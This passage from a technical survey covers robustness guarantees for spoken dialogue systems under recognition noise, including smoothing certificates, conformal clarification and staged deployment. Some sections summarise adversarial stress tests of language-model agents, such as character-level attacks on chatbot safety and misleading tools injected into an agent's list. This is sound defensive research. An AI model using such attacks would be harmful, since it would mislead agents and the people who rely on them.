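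$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \le \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[C_\xi(\pi) + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[W_\xi(s,a)\big]\Big]$$

where the inner average covers the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation, with less weight on later ones. In the counterexample the added term is 0.19, exactly the missing cost. It puts the bold action over the budget and leaves the cautious one within it.

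SPiDR adds a penalty of this kind to the cost during training, using the largest distance over all simulators. Any policy that keeps the penalised cost within the budget provably keeps the real cost within it too, but if the penalty is large, there may be no such policy.

The designer cannot calculate the exact penalty without data from the real system. SPiDR therefore replaces it with a constant $\lambda$ times the variance of the next states that several randomly drawn simulators predict. A theorem relates this variance to the true distance, but it assumes that the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the real system from the average simulator is small. This assumption excludes any event that no simulator can produce. The theorem also assumes that the predicted next states always vary by some minimum amount, since simulators that all made the same wrong prediction would produce no penalty.

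The counterexample shows how important the choice of $\lambda$ is. All its simulators are identical, but their sampled next states still differ by chance. The variance of these samples is close to 0.25 for both actions however small $\varepsilon$ is, so the designer can't use it to decide how large the penalty should be.

SPiDR nevertheless worked well on two real robots, a remote-controlled car and a four-legged walker. It stayed within the cost budget on both, whereas ordinary domain randomisation stayed within it in simulation but exceeded it on both robots. With SPiDR, the walker completed all its trials without falling. With RAMU, an earlier robust method run at its default settings, it followed commands in only 12% of trials. Applying SPiDR to dialogue would require a meaningful distance between states, and there is no obvious one between a state where the caller wants Boston and one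 where the caller wants Austin.

### Randomised smoothing for policies

Randomised smoothing gives a certificate, which is a guarantee calculated for one particular trained system. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), the system classifies many copies of an input with random Gaussian noise added and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input can only slightly change how often each answer appears, so an answer with a large enough majority stays the most common. The system estimates these frequencies from random samples, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty. Adding more noise lets the guarantee cover larger changes to the input but makes the system less accurate.

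Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method from single inputs to whole episodes. Their policy adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation. An adversary may also change the observations and can choose each change after seeing what has happened so far. The square root of the sum of all its squared changes must not exceed a budget $B$. If the smoothed policy succeeds with probability $p$ without the adversary, then with it

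$$P(\text{success}) \ge \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A success rate of 90% cannot fall below 78% if $B$ is half of $\sigma$, below 61% if they are equal, or below 24% if $B$ is twice $\sigma$. The bound allows individual actions to change as long as the episode still succeeds. It is also the best possible without further assumptions about the environment.

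Kumar and colleagues tested the method on two control tasks and two Atari games. In Cartpole, where the policy balances a pole, and in a one-point version of Pong, the method guaranteed better performance than an unprotected policy achieved under attack. The guarantees did not hold up over a full game of Pong.

*CROP* (Wu, Li et al., 2021) limits the change at each step to some size $b$, so the total change over $H$ steps is at most $b\sqrt{H}$. If $b$ is a quarter of $\sigma$, a 90% success rate can fall no lower than 72% over eight steps and 51% over 25. *CROP* also calculates how large a change each state can tolerate before the policy's action changes, then searches every sequence of actions an adversary could cause. This gives a tighter bound on reward, but it requires a deterministic environment, and callers do not always answer the same question the same way.

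Recognition errors are too large for these certificates. Suppose the policy receives a list of cities with a 1 beside the recognised city and a 0 beside every other. Replacing Boston with Austin changes two entries by 1 each, a change of size $\sqrt{2}$. To keep the guarantee at 78% after a single such error, $\sigma$ would have to be about 2.8. The noise would then be nearly three times the difference between a 1 and a 0, and the policy could hardly distinguish the recognised city from the others.

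### Smoothing for speech and text

Smoothing can also take place before recognition. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) certifies that a transcript stays within a chosen distance of a target sentence if the audio changes by no more than a certain amount. As with WER, a transcript can be close to the target and still contain the wrong city. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) adds that putting noise in the raw waveform gives a different guarantee from putting it in features extracted from the waveform, even when the certified size is numerically the same. Neither kind of noise resembles the fluent speech that a television in the room would add.

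For text, the smoothing noise is random word deletion. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced this approach, and *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) extended it to classification with more than two categories. The method deletes each word with probability $q$, classifies what remains, repeats this thousands of times and returns the most common category. The certificate covers any $r$ insertions, deletions or substitutions. Earlier certificates that covered only substitutions fail if someone inserts a single word.

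The proof resembles the coupling argument. If two texts differ by $r$ substituted words, random deletion removes all of those words with probability $q^r$, and what remains can then be identical. The share of votes for any category can so change by at most $1-q^r$, and the winner stays the same if it leads by at least $2(1-q^r)$. When the program deletes 80% of the words, guaranteeing the result requires a lead of 40 percentage points against one substitution, 72 against two and 98 against three. Four substitutions would require a lead of more than 100 points, so the guarantee fails even if the vote is unanimous.

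On news items averaging 38 words, Huang and colleagues certified a median of two edits, and accuracy fell from 94.8% to 93.3%. On articles averaging 385 words, deleting 95% of the words gave a median of eight certified edits. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) varies the deletion rate with the length of the text, which increased the median number of texts that a certificate covers by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In *CERT-ED* each extra edit multiplied that number by several million, so the increase corresponds to roughly four or five more edits.

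A spoken request is much shorter than a news item. If the program deletes 80% of the words in "need a flight to Boston", the city remains in only 20% of the copies. With two equally likely cities, the classifier can then be right in at most 60% of the copies. Its lead over the other city is at most 20 points, which is too small to guarantee that the prediction stays the same after even one edit.

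Better smoothing cannot solve the problem of errors that turn one valid request into another. "Need a flight to Boston" and "need a flight to Austin" differ by one word, and a system certified to give both the same destination would be wrong for one of the callers. The system needs to ask a clarifying question instead. A useful certificate would therefore have to cover the outcome of the whole call when words are substituted. Kumar and colleagues' certificate covers the overall outcome, but for small numerical changes.

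The number of recognition errors in an utterance also has no fixed limit. If each word in a ten-word utterance has an independent 15% chance of being wrong, 18% of utterances contain more than two errors, and about 80% of eight-turn calls include at least one such utterance. Real errors are correlated, so they cluster in particular calls, and a hallucination can replace a whole sentence. A certificate covering up to two word edits would therefore hold throughout some calls and fail at almost every turn of others.

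### Certificates for language-model agents

No published certificate appears to cover a dialogue policy's task success under speech recognition errors. The closest work certifies other properties of language models and the agents built on them.

*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that a chatbot avoids harmful replies for $k$ turns while an adversary changes up to five characters in each message. If each turn is safe with probability at least $p$, the simplest bound is $p^k$, which, like $(1-\varepsilon)^H$, shrinks as the conversation gets longer. Liu and colleagues prove that no better bound exists without further assumptions, then improve on it by grouping similar conversation states and assuming that a safe conversation seldom moves quickly towards an unsafe one.

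For GPT-4o, Liu and colleagues' bound is 0.55 over five turns and 0.32 over ten. In tests with a stronger attack, the model stayed safe in 78% of five-turn conversations and 62% of ten-turn ones. They estimate several quantities in the bound from samples, although the theory defines them by the worst case, so the bound may be too high if the samples missed the worst states. The bound also covers only safety, so an agent that refused every request would have a perfect certificate without completing any tasks.

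*CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) certifies single actions by an agent that uses tools. Its program permits an action only if it would be acceptable for every tool result in a specified neighbourhood of the one received. In the paper's example, a credit check returns a risk score of 0.46, and the limit for approving a transaction is 0.60. The result may be mislabelled and come from a sanctions check, where the limit is 0.52, and the score may be up to 0.10 too low. Either error alone leaves the transaction within the limit, but both together give a score of 0.56 against a limit of 0.52, so the program sends the case to a person.

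Delattre and colleagues prove that separate certificates for labels and numbers do not guarantee safety when a label and a number are both wrong. The same problem arises in dialogue when a recogniser returns the wrong city with too high a confidence score. If a neighbourhood included both Boston and Austin, the policy could never book a ticket to either without confirmation. Their method works because tool results have a few fields with known types. They consider it infeasible to smooth a language model's judgement of a whole transcript.

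Other researchers give statistical bounds that hold over a stated distribution of conditions but don't cover the worst case. Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, chose this approach partly because tool descriptions have no natural measure of a small change. They ran 1,000 trials in which a language model kept adding misleading tools to the agent's list. They concluded with 95% confidence that the agent would choose suitable tools throughout a trial at most about 20% of the time. This upper bound certifies that the agent is fragile. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, similarly bound the probability of catastrophic replies over a distribution of conversations.

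A designer could do the same for a dialogue policy. If the policy succeeds in 950 of 1,000 independent simulated calls, its success rate in that simulator is at least 93.7% with 95% confidence. For eight-turn calls on a real channel with $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the coupling bound lowers this minimum to 78.8%. The value of $\varepsilon$ must be estimated from real calls, and a designer who has enough of them can estimate the success rate directly.

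## Detecting and handling unmodelled noise after deployment

Once a dialogue system is deployed, its operator can measure the real noise instead of assuming a limit on it. The operator has to detect that conditions have changed, work out what the confidence scores now mean, and keep the policy from doing damage until it has been adapted. The evidence for these measures comes mostly from separate tests of recognisers, intent classifiers and language-model agents. Few involve a dialogue policy whose noise changed after deployment.

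### Signs that conditions have changed

Confidence scores are the easiest signal to monitor, because the system already records them and nobody has to label anything. The operator records the share of turns in each score range while the system is working well, then compares later days with that baseline. The comparison reveals a noisier line if the scores fall along with accuracy.

A speech recogniser's confidence scores may not fall enough in heavy noise. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, mixed speech-like noise into recordings at 29 levels and transcribed them with a version of Whisper. Word errors rose quickly once the noise was louder than the speech, but the confidence scores stayed fairly well calibrated until the noise had risen another 5 to 10 decibels. Beyond that, 10% to 20% of the tokens (words or parts of words)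 were wrong despite a confidence above 0.7. The researchers had already removed obvious hallucinations, so overconfidence could be worse in a live system.

Examining words and scores together reveals more than examining scores alone. For MovieBot's text-level error generator, Fazel-Zarandi and colleagues found a Kullback–Leibler divergence of only 0.03 between simulated and real scores, yet their discriminator still distinguished the two kinds of turn 75% of the time. An operator can train the same kind of classifier to distinguish this week's turns from older ones. The original discriminator also used the correct transcripts, but these added only about two percentage points to its accuracy, so the test could run on unlabelled calls. With 1,000 independent test turns, half from each period, an accuracy above about 53% would be unlikely by chance.

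A change in the input does not always harm the system, and the size of the change is a poor predictor of the harm. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, compared samples of 1,000 real prompts using MAUVE, a measure of similarity from 0 to 1. Random samples scored 0.96, samples from different periods 0.54 and samples from different groups of users 0.61. They then trained models on one set of prompts and compared them with models trained on prompts from the test setting. Models trained on an earlier period lost 44% of comparisons and won 37%. Models trained on another user group lost 87% and won 2%, although the shift was slightly smaller by MAUVE. Part of this difference may arise because the two models in each comparison over time were trained partly on data from the same months.

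Callers' reactions are closer to what the operator cares about. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) uses a language model to find turns in which users repeat or rephrase a request. If 10% of turns normally contain a correction or repeat, the operator needs about 320 turns for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15% at the 5% significance level. That is just over 50 six-turn calls, or more if corrections cluster in some calls.

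A correction can also mean that the caller has changed their mind. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) distinguishes explicit revisions, where users replace an earlier requirement, from implicit conflicts, where they contradict one without acknowledging it. Someone has to listen to a sample of calls to find out whether misrecognitions or changes of mind have become more common. For agents with tools, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) also recommends monitoring which tools the agent calls and repeating stress tests when the pattern changes.

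The table gives the likely effect of four kinds of noise on these signals.

| Noise | Confidence scores | Corrections and repeats | Classifier comparing old and new turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louder hiss on many lines | Fall, but too little in heavy noise | Rise | Detects missing and altered words |
| One caller's "Boston" always becomes "Austin" | May stay high | Rise in that caller's calls | Probably misses it |
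| Television in the room | May stay high | Rise if the caller objects | Detects unusual words if many calls contain them |
| "Yes" invented during a pause | May stay high | Rise only if the caller notices | Probably misses it |

An operator who relies on automatic alarms could therefore miss rare but serious errors, and needs to check some calls at random.

### Restoring the meaning of a confidence score

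A confidence score can become unreliable even when callers and phone lines stay the same. *On Modeling ASR Word Confidence* (2019) describes how updating the recogniser changes the scores that later components rely on. The remedy is a learned function that converts each raw score into the probability that the output is correct. To fit this function, staff listen to a random sample of turns and record whether the system understood each one.

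Suppose they label 400 turns for a system that uses MovieBot's 2017 rewards. Under these rewards, the best policy executes a request if its probability is above 0.8125 and elicits the request again if the probability is below 0.5. For simplicity, the recogniser gives only three scores.

| Raw score | Turns | Correct | Accuracy | 95% interval | Action by raw score | Action by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
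| 0.95 | 150 | 132 | 0.88 | 0.82–0.92 | Execute | Execute |
| 0.85 | 150 | 105 | 0.70 | 0.62–0.77 | Execute | Confirm |
| 0.65 | 100 | 45 | 0.45 | 0.36–0.55 | Confirm | Elicit |

At a raw score of 0.85, switching from executing to confirming raises the average reward from 3.4 to 5.2 points. The sample is too small to settle the best action at 0.65, but the wrong choice there lowers the reward only slightly. If the true accuracy at that score is 0.45, eliciting earns 4 points and confirming earns 3.7.

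Real scores take many values, so the operator fits a curve. Platt scaling uses a curve with two adjustable numbers, $a$ and $b$, to turn a raw score $s$ into a probability $p$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}, \qquad z = \log\frac{s}{1-s}$$

With $a = 0.94$ and $b = -0.78$, the curve matches all three accuracies in the table. The policy can then receive $p$ instead of $s$ and keep its old thresholds, with no retraining. It now executes only when the raw score is above about 0.92 and elicits when it is below about 0.70.

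Because the curve is an average over calls, it would assign 0.84 to both channels in the two-channel example, although the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6. Huo and colleagues addressed this by training a small network to find tokens whose scores were probably too high and to lower only those scores. In heavy noise, this reduced the average calibration error from 0.086 to 0.036, whereas choosing one correction for each noise level reduced it only to 0.082. But training and testing used the same kind of artificial noise, so the result may not carry over to unfamiliar sounds. The scores also became hardly any better at separating right tokens from wrong ones. Recalibration helps a policy use a score as a probability, but it does not reveal errors that the original score did not separate from correct tokens.

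Language-model agents can state their own confidence, but these statements are weak evidence. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence late in the tasks.

Lin and colleagues also show that calibrating each step does not calibrate the whole task. For example, if each of the eight turns in a call has a 90% chance of being right, the call is error-free 43% of the time when errors are independent, and 90% of the time when they all fall in the same calls. Staff therefore need to label the outcomes of whole calls as well as single turns.

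### Conformal prediction and clarifying questions

Conformal prediction replaces a single best guess with a set of candidates that contains the right one at a chosen rate. *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition* (den Hengst et al., 2024) uses this set to decide whether to ask a clarifying question and which candidates to offer in it.

The method needs $n$ labelled requests that the intent classifier did not see in training. For each, a program computes a score, one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct intent. It sorts the scores and takes the $k$-th smallest as the cut-off $\hat q$, where

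$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and $\alpha$ is the error rate the designer will accept. For a new request, the set contains every intent with a probability of at least $1-\hat q$.

With 199 labelled requests and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is 180. Suppose the 180th smallest score is 0.92, so every intent with a probability of at least 0.08 enters the set. A caller makes an unclear request, and the classifier gives 0.62 to booking a flight, 0.25 to changing a booking and 0.06 to checking a flight's status. The set contains the first two, so the system asks whether the caller wants a new flight or a change to an existing booking.

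The guarantee requires the new request to be exchangeable with the 199 labelled ones, meaning that every order of the 200 requests is equally likely. The new request's score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 200, so it is among the lowest 180 with probability 0.9. The argument holds for any classifier, but a poor one produces larger sets. The 90% is an average over possible samples of labelled requests. For a particular sample, the true rate will usually be between 86% and 94%.

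den Hengst and colleagues act at once if the set contains one intent, and ask a clarifying question if it contains up to seven. If it contains more, the system asks the caller to rephrase or transfers the call to a person. The table gives four of their eight results. The share acted on at once excludes rejected requests.

| Requests | Target | Right intent in set | Acted on at once | Mean options per question | Rejected as too ambiguous |
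|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air travel (ATIS) | 99% | 99% | 98% | 2.5 | 0% |
| Home assistant and other tasks (HWU64) | 95% | 95% | 82% | 2.8 | 1% |
| Public banking data (B77) | 97% | 98% | 73% | 2.8 | 4% |
| Dutch banking data from industry | 90% | 91% | 25% | 3.5 | 11% |

The method met its target in every setting, but on the Dutch data it would ask a clarifying question for about two thirds of all requests. The guarantee limits errors but not the number of questions. The researchers also split each dataset at random or nearly so, which made the labelled and test requests exchangeable by design, whereas exchangeability is not assured after deployment.

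Some input, such as speech from a television, has no correct intent, so no set of known intents can contain the right answer. On one dataset that included out-of-scope requests, the standard method detected them with an F1 score of only 0.07. Tuning it on examples of such requests raised the score to 0.91, but an operator has no examples of noise that nobody has yet observed. The tuned settings would also make the system ask more and longer questions in ordinary use.

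Recent work extends conformal prediction to multi-turn conversations. *Conf-Gen* (2026) guarantees, at a chosen rate, that a chatbot has asked enough clarifying questions before it answers. A language model scores how ambiguous the request still is, and the guarantee held in tests on ClariQ, a public collection of questions and clarifications. As the required rate rose, the chatbot had to ask more questions. The guarantee covers only ambiguity, so it does not protect against a clear but misheard request, such as "a flight to Austin" when the caller said Boston.

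A system that decides after each turn whether to stop has more chances to make a mistake. If each of five turns has a 10% error rate, up to half of the conversations could contain an error. Allowing 2% per turn would keep the total within 10%, but it would produce larger prediction sets. *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2026) presents a method that controls the error rate over the whole process, even when the number of turns varies. In question-answering tests, the method met the target rate with fewer turns and smaller sets. Unlike the fixed questions in those tests, a caller's answers depend on what the system asks.

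### Conformal prediction when conditions drift

Noise breaks the guarantee when it makes new requests harder than the labelled ones. Suppose the prediction sets contain the right intent for 95% of requests on quiet lines and 70% on noisy ones. If 80% of calls are quiet, the average is the advertised 90%. If the share of quiet calls falls to half, the average drops to 82.5%. Even before the change, coverage on noisy lines was only 70%. *From Debate to Decision* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to groups of language models, notes both limits and suggests online methods for changing conditions.

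Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, published the basic online method. It starts with the target error rate $\alpha$ and adjusts the working rate $\alpha_t$ after every prediction:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ controls the size of the adjustment. With a target of 0.1 and their choice of $\gamma = 0.005$, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which makes later sets larger. Each success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss.

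The method needs no assumption about how conditions change. After $T$ predictions, the observed error rate satisfies

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{T\gamma}$$

If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the set contains every possible answer and cannot miss, so $\alpha_t$ rises again. If $\alpha_t$ exceeds 1, the set is empty and always misses, so $\alpha_t$ falls. It therefore stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Its total change is $\gamma$ times the sum of $\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t$, so that sum is also bounded. Dividing the sum by $T$ proves the result.

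With $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, the bound is 18 percentage points after 1,000 turns and 1.8 after 10,000. A larger $\gamma$ tightens the bound but makes the set sizes fluctuate more. In tests on stock-market volatility, the adaptive method stayed close to 90% coverage through the 2008 financial crisis, when the fixed method failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae.

In dialogue, the method has two serious weaknesses. It requires the right answer after every turn, but a caller who says nothing may not have noticed a mistake. Staff could label a random 2% of turns, but collecting 10,000 labelled turns would then take 500,000 turns of conversation. The guarantee also holds only on average over the whole stream of data, as *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out. A system could satisfy it while failing the same caller every time, or by listing every intent in 90% of turns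 and none in the rest.

### Restricted actions and transfer to a person

A clarifying question helps only if the system can understand the answer. If the recogniser always transcribes one caller's "Boston" as "Austin", the system should ask in another way once the caller rejects "Austin", for example by offering numbered options to choose from on the keypad.

Finding out what was wrong also helps the system correct it. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash fixed 81.7% of the errors planted in its responses when it received no feedback, 84.9% when told only that the response was wrong, and 90.9% when told what the problem was. A language model wrote the feedback, and real callers may be less clear.

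The operator can also restrict what the policy may do. Weisz and colleagues used an execution mask, a set of rules that assigns zero probability to unsuitable actions, such as recommending a restaurant before the caller has asked for anything. During an alarm, a similar rule could block ticket sales until the caller confirms the city, and it would take effect immediately, without training. A spoken confirmation would fail if the system recognised a "yes" the caller never said, so a keypad press is safer before an irreversible sale. The operator should lift the rule when conditions recover, to avoid needless confirmations.

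Transferring the call to a person works even when the recogniser fails. In the earlier example, where the recogniser got 30% of requests right and repeating them did not help, the best action lost 5.4 points on average. If a transfer carries a 12-point penalty and the person always completes the request, which earns 10 points, transferring loses only 2. A simple rule, such as transferring after two failed attempts at the same slot, does not require the system to identify the noise. But if a fault affects every line at once, there may not be enough staff to take the calls.

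The number of transfers depends on how well the system recognises its own mistakes. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu et al., 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audit cases, in which an agent answers a question from a patient's records. For each system, the study chose the rule that sent the fewest cases to a clinician while meeting a reliability target, then tested it unchanged on new cases. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but to qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed a clinician to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Qualification assumes that later cases come from the same population as the test cases, so a change in noise would require a new test.

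### Learning from live calls

A belief tracker adapts within a call by weighing several hypotheses, but it depends on the recogniser to supply the right one. *Modelling User Behaviour in the HIS-POMDP Dialogue Manager* (Keizer, Gašić and colleagues) added a model of what callers are likely to say next and used it to rescore the recogniser's ranked lists. In simulation at a 30% error rate, this raised the accuracy of the top hypothesis from 76.6% to 79.1%. On 4,231 real turns recorded in noisy conditions, accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 73.2%.

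Choosing the best hypothesis from every list would have given 91.5% accuracy in simulation but only 77.2% on real calls. This confirms the earlier concern that the simulated lists contain the right answer too often.

Some policies, such as GP-SARSA, also estimate their uncertainty about the value of each action, so they can explore where they have little experience. This matters when the dialogues involve real callers, who have to put up with bad experiments. But when Weisz and colleagues let GP-SARSA choose among all 1,035 actions without an execution mask, training took 8.63 days of computation, compared with 6.45 hours for ACER. GP-SARSA's uncertainty also depends on the inputs it receives, and a clearly recognised sentence from a television may resemble inputs it has seen before.

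A policy that learns directly from callers needs a reward, and callers' reactions are an imperfect one. A caller may repeat a request because the system misheard it or because the answer was unsatisfactory. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* calls such feedback "noisy as a learning signal" in its full title. The operator can ask callers whether the call succeeded, as in the 900-dialogue human test, but those who hang up in frustration will not answer.

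A safer approach is to update the simulator from logs and retrain the policy offline. After transcribing a sample of recent calls, the operator can rebuild the fragment confusion matrix and the model of confidence scores, or refit the training range by maximum likelihood. Fazel-Zarandi and colleagues suggest filtering out implausible confusions by phonetic similarity or a minimum frequency, then adjusting the remaining counts to keep the same WER. A minimum frequency would also remove rare but real errors, so the operator should listen to the rare confusions before removing them. The sample should also include pauses and background speech, so that the operator can estimate how often the simulator should produce an invented "yes".

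The first callers may not resemble later ones. Suppose a company opens its system to office staff first, and 90% of their calls are quiet. In the two-channel example, a policy without memory would learn from these calls to execute every request. If only 60% of later calls are quiet, that policy would average 5.16 points, while always confirming would average 5.68.

Seegmiller and Preum found evidence of the same risk when they grouped users by how early they joined and how often they wrote. Models trained on one group nearly always performed worse on another. The effect may be exaggerated, since frequent users often sent near-identical prompts and a model trained on their group could have seen close copies of the test prompts. The operator can reduce the risk by recruiting early callers from all the groups the system will serve, or by giving underrepresented groups more weight when refitting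 the simulator.

### What live dialogues guarantee

Live dialogues give a guarantee that needs no model of the noise. If $n$ independent calls succeed at an observed rate $\hat p$, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that this differs from the true rate $p$ by $\varepsilon$ or more:

$$P(|\hat p-p| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\log 40/(2n)}$. Weisz and colleagues collected about 300 dialogues per policy, with success rates of about 89%. For $n = 300$, $\varepsilon$ is 0.078, so the 95% interval runs from about 81% to 97%. An interval designed for success rates is narrower, about 85% to 92%. To reduce Hoeffding's margin to two percentage points, they would have needed about 4,600 dialogues per policy.

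The interval applies only to the population and noise sampled, in this case paid workers with assigned tasks and one commercial recogniser. If television noise later affected 10% of calls and all of them failed, success would fall from 89% to about 80%, below the interval. Checking the results repeatedly and stopping at a convenient moment also weakens the guarantee. An operator who checks ten times can correct for this by dividing the 5% error probability among the checks, which widens the margin at 300 calls to ten points.

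Recorded dialogues can also provide an interval for the value of a policy that has never been used in a dialogue. Tetreault, Bohus and Litman (2007), in *Estimating the Reliability of MDP Policies*, used 100 dialogues between a tutoring system and 20 students. They counted the transitions between states and computed the best policy from the observed frequencies. They then drew 1,000 sets of transition probabilities from Dirichlet distributions based on the counts, calculated the policy's value under each set, and took the middle 95% of the values as the interval.

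| State information | Estimated reward | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer was correct | 6.15 | 0.21 to 23.73 |
| Correctness and the student's certainty | 31.92 | −5.31 to 60.48 |
| Both, plus whether the concept was repeated | 42.56 | 28.37 to 59.29 |

Rewards ranged from −100 to 100, depending on how much each student learned. The second policy looked good on average but might have had a negative value. Even these wide intervals are probably too narrow, because each student's five dialogues shared one reward, leaving only 20 independent outcomes. All 1,000 models also assign zero probability to any transition that never occurred in the recordings. The interval therefore does not account for unmodelled noise, and only new calls can reveal its effect.

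### Releasing a changed policy in stages

Current practice limits how many callers a bad update can reach. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes four stages: developers freeze a candidate, test it offline, try it on a limited share of the work (a canary release), and adopt it only if it meets criteria set in advance. Someone must have the authority to stop the trial, and the old version must be ready to be restored.

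For high-risk uses, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends starting with a shadow deployment, in which the new system runs alongside the old one but nobody acts on its output. This is less informative for a dialogue policy, because once the new policy would have asked a different question from the old one, the caller's next answer no longer shows how the new policy would have performed.

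A canary release avoids this problem because callers respond to the new policy. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) gives the example of sending 10% of live traffic to the new version, with automatic rollback if its results deteriorate. For a system with 3,000 calls a day and 89% success, one day of this trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about six percentage points. Two weeks would give the same chance of detecting a fall of about 1.5 points, if calls are independent.

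Conditions may also change during the trial. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) warns that the comparison then rests on shifting data, and that the drift may already have corrupted the new version. Randomly assigning callers to the two versions over the same days exposes both to the same changes. If the policy keeps learning during the trial, *Evidence-Governed Adoption* treats each version as a new candidate unless a separately justified procedure for online learning covers it. Without such a procedure, no version of a policy that updates after every call would accumulate the 300 dialogues needed for even an eight-point margin.
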